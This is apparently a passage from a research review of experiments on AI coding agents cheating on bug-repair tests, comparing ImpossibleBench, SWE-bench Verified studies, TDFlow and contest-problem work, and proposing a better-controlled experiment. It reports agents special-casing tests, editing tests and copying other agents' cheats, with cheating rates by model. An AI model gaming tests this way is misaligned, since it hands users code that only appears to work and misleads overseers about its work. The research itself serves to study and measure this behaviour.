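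Repair agents can also find other agents' code in the projects they work on. If a project has accepted agent code that special-cases a test, a new agent might follow that example. Vaid's experiments make this plausible, but they used short contest problems, each with a faulty test.

### Why ordinary bug repair looks different

Li and colleagues' experiment and ImpossibleBench both tested GPT-5 on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A reading of 50 patches from Li and colleagues' experiment found no cheating, but GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks in ImpossibleBench. Because the same model was in both experiments, a difference in training can't fully explain such different results.

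Instructions don't explain the difference either. Zhong and colleagues found that they have a large effect when they varied the wording and the option to give up, as did Vaid when varying the sentence about acceptance. But Li and colleagues told their agents to pass every supplied test before submitting, and did not forbid editing the tests or special-casing. Going by ImpossibleBench's results, those instructions should have encouraged cheating.

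The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues' agents could pass the tests without cheating. An agent that understands the bug can pass a fair test with a real fix, which may well be easier than a convincing cheat. The contest problems support this, because the agents cheated far more when the tests were unfair. But the explanation is partly conjecture. Gabor and colleagues found the unfair tests in their data rather than creating them, so those problems may differ from the others in other ways. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests deliberately, but they counted every pass on an altered task as a cheat and relied on imperfect monitors to detect cheating on the original tasks, so the two cheating rates are not directly comparable.

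A better experiment would give the same agents the same bugs, with fair tests in one condition and altered tests in the other, and have people read the patches without knowing which condition each came from. A third condition could use fair tests for bugs that the agents can't fix. Li and colleagues' agents failed to fix about a third of the bugs even with the tests, and an agent that can't find a real fix may be more likely to cheat.

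Zhong and colleagues varied whether agents could edit the tests and found that this changed how they cheated. It is less clear how much blocking edits to test folders contributed to the low cheating rate in TDFlow, because TDFlow also gave its models fair tests. In Li and colleagues' experiment, agents could edit the tests, but doing so could not improve their scores.

The effect of training is the hardest to establish. Baker and colleagues show that training can change how openly a model cheats, and the differences between models suggest that it also changes how often they cheat. But models from different developers differ in many ways besides training, and their ranking depends on the experiment. Vaid notes that in work by Hu and colleagues (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, whereas in Vaid's own experiments, the only Claude model tested was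 also the only model that never cheated.
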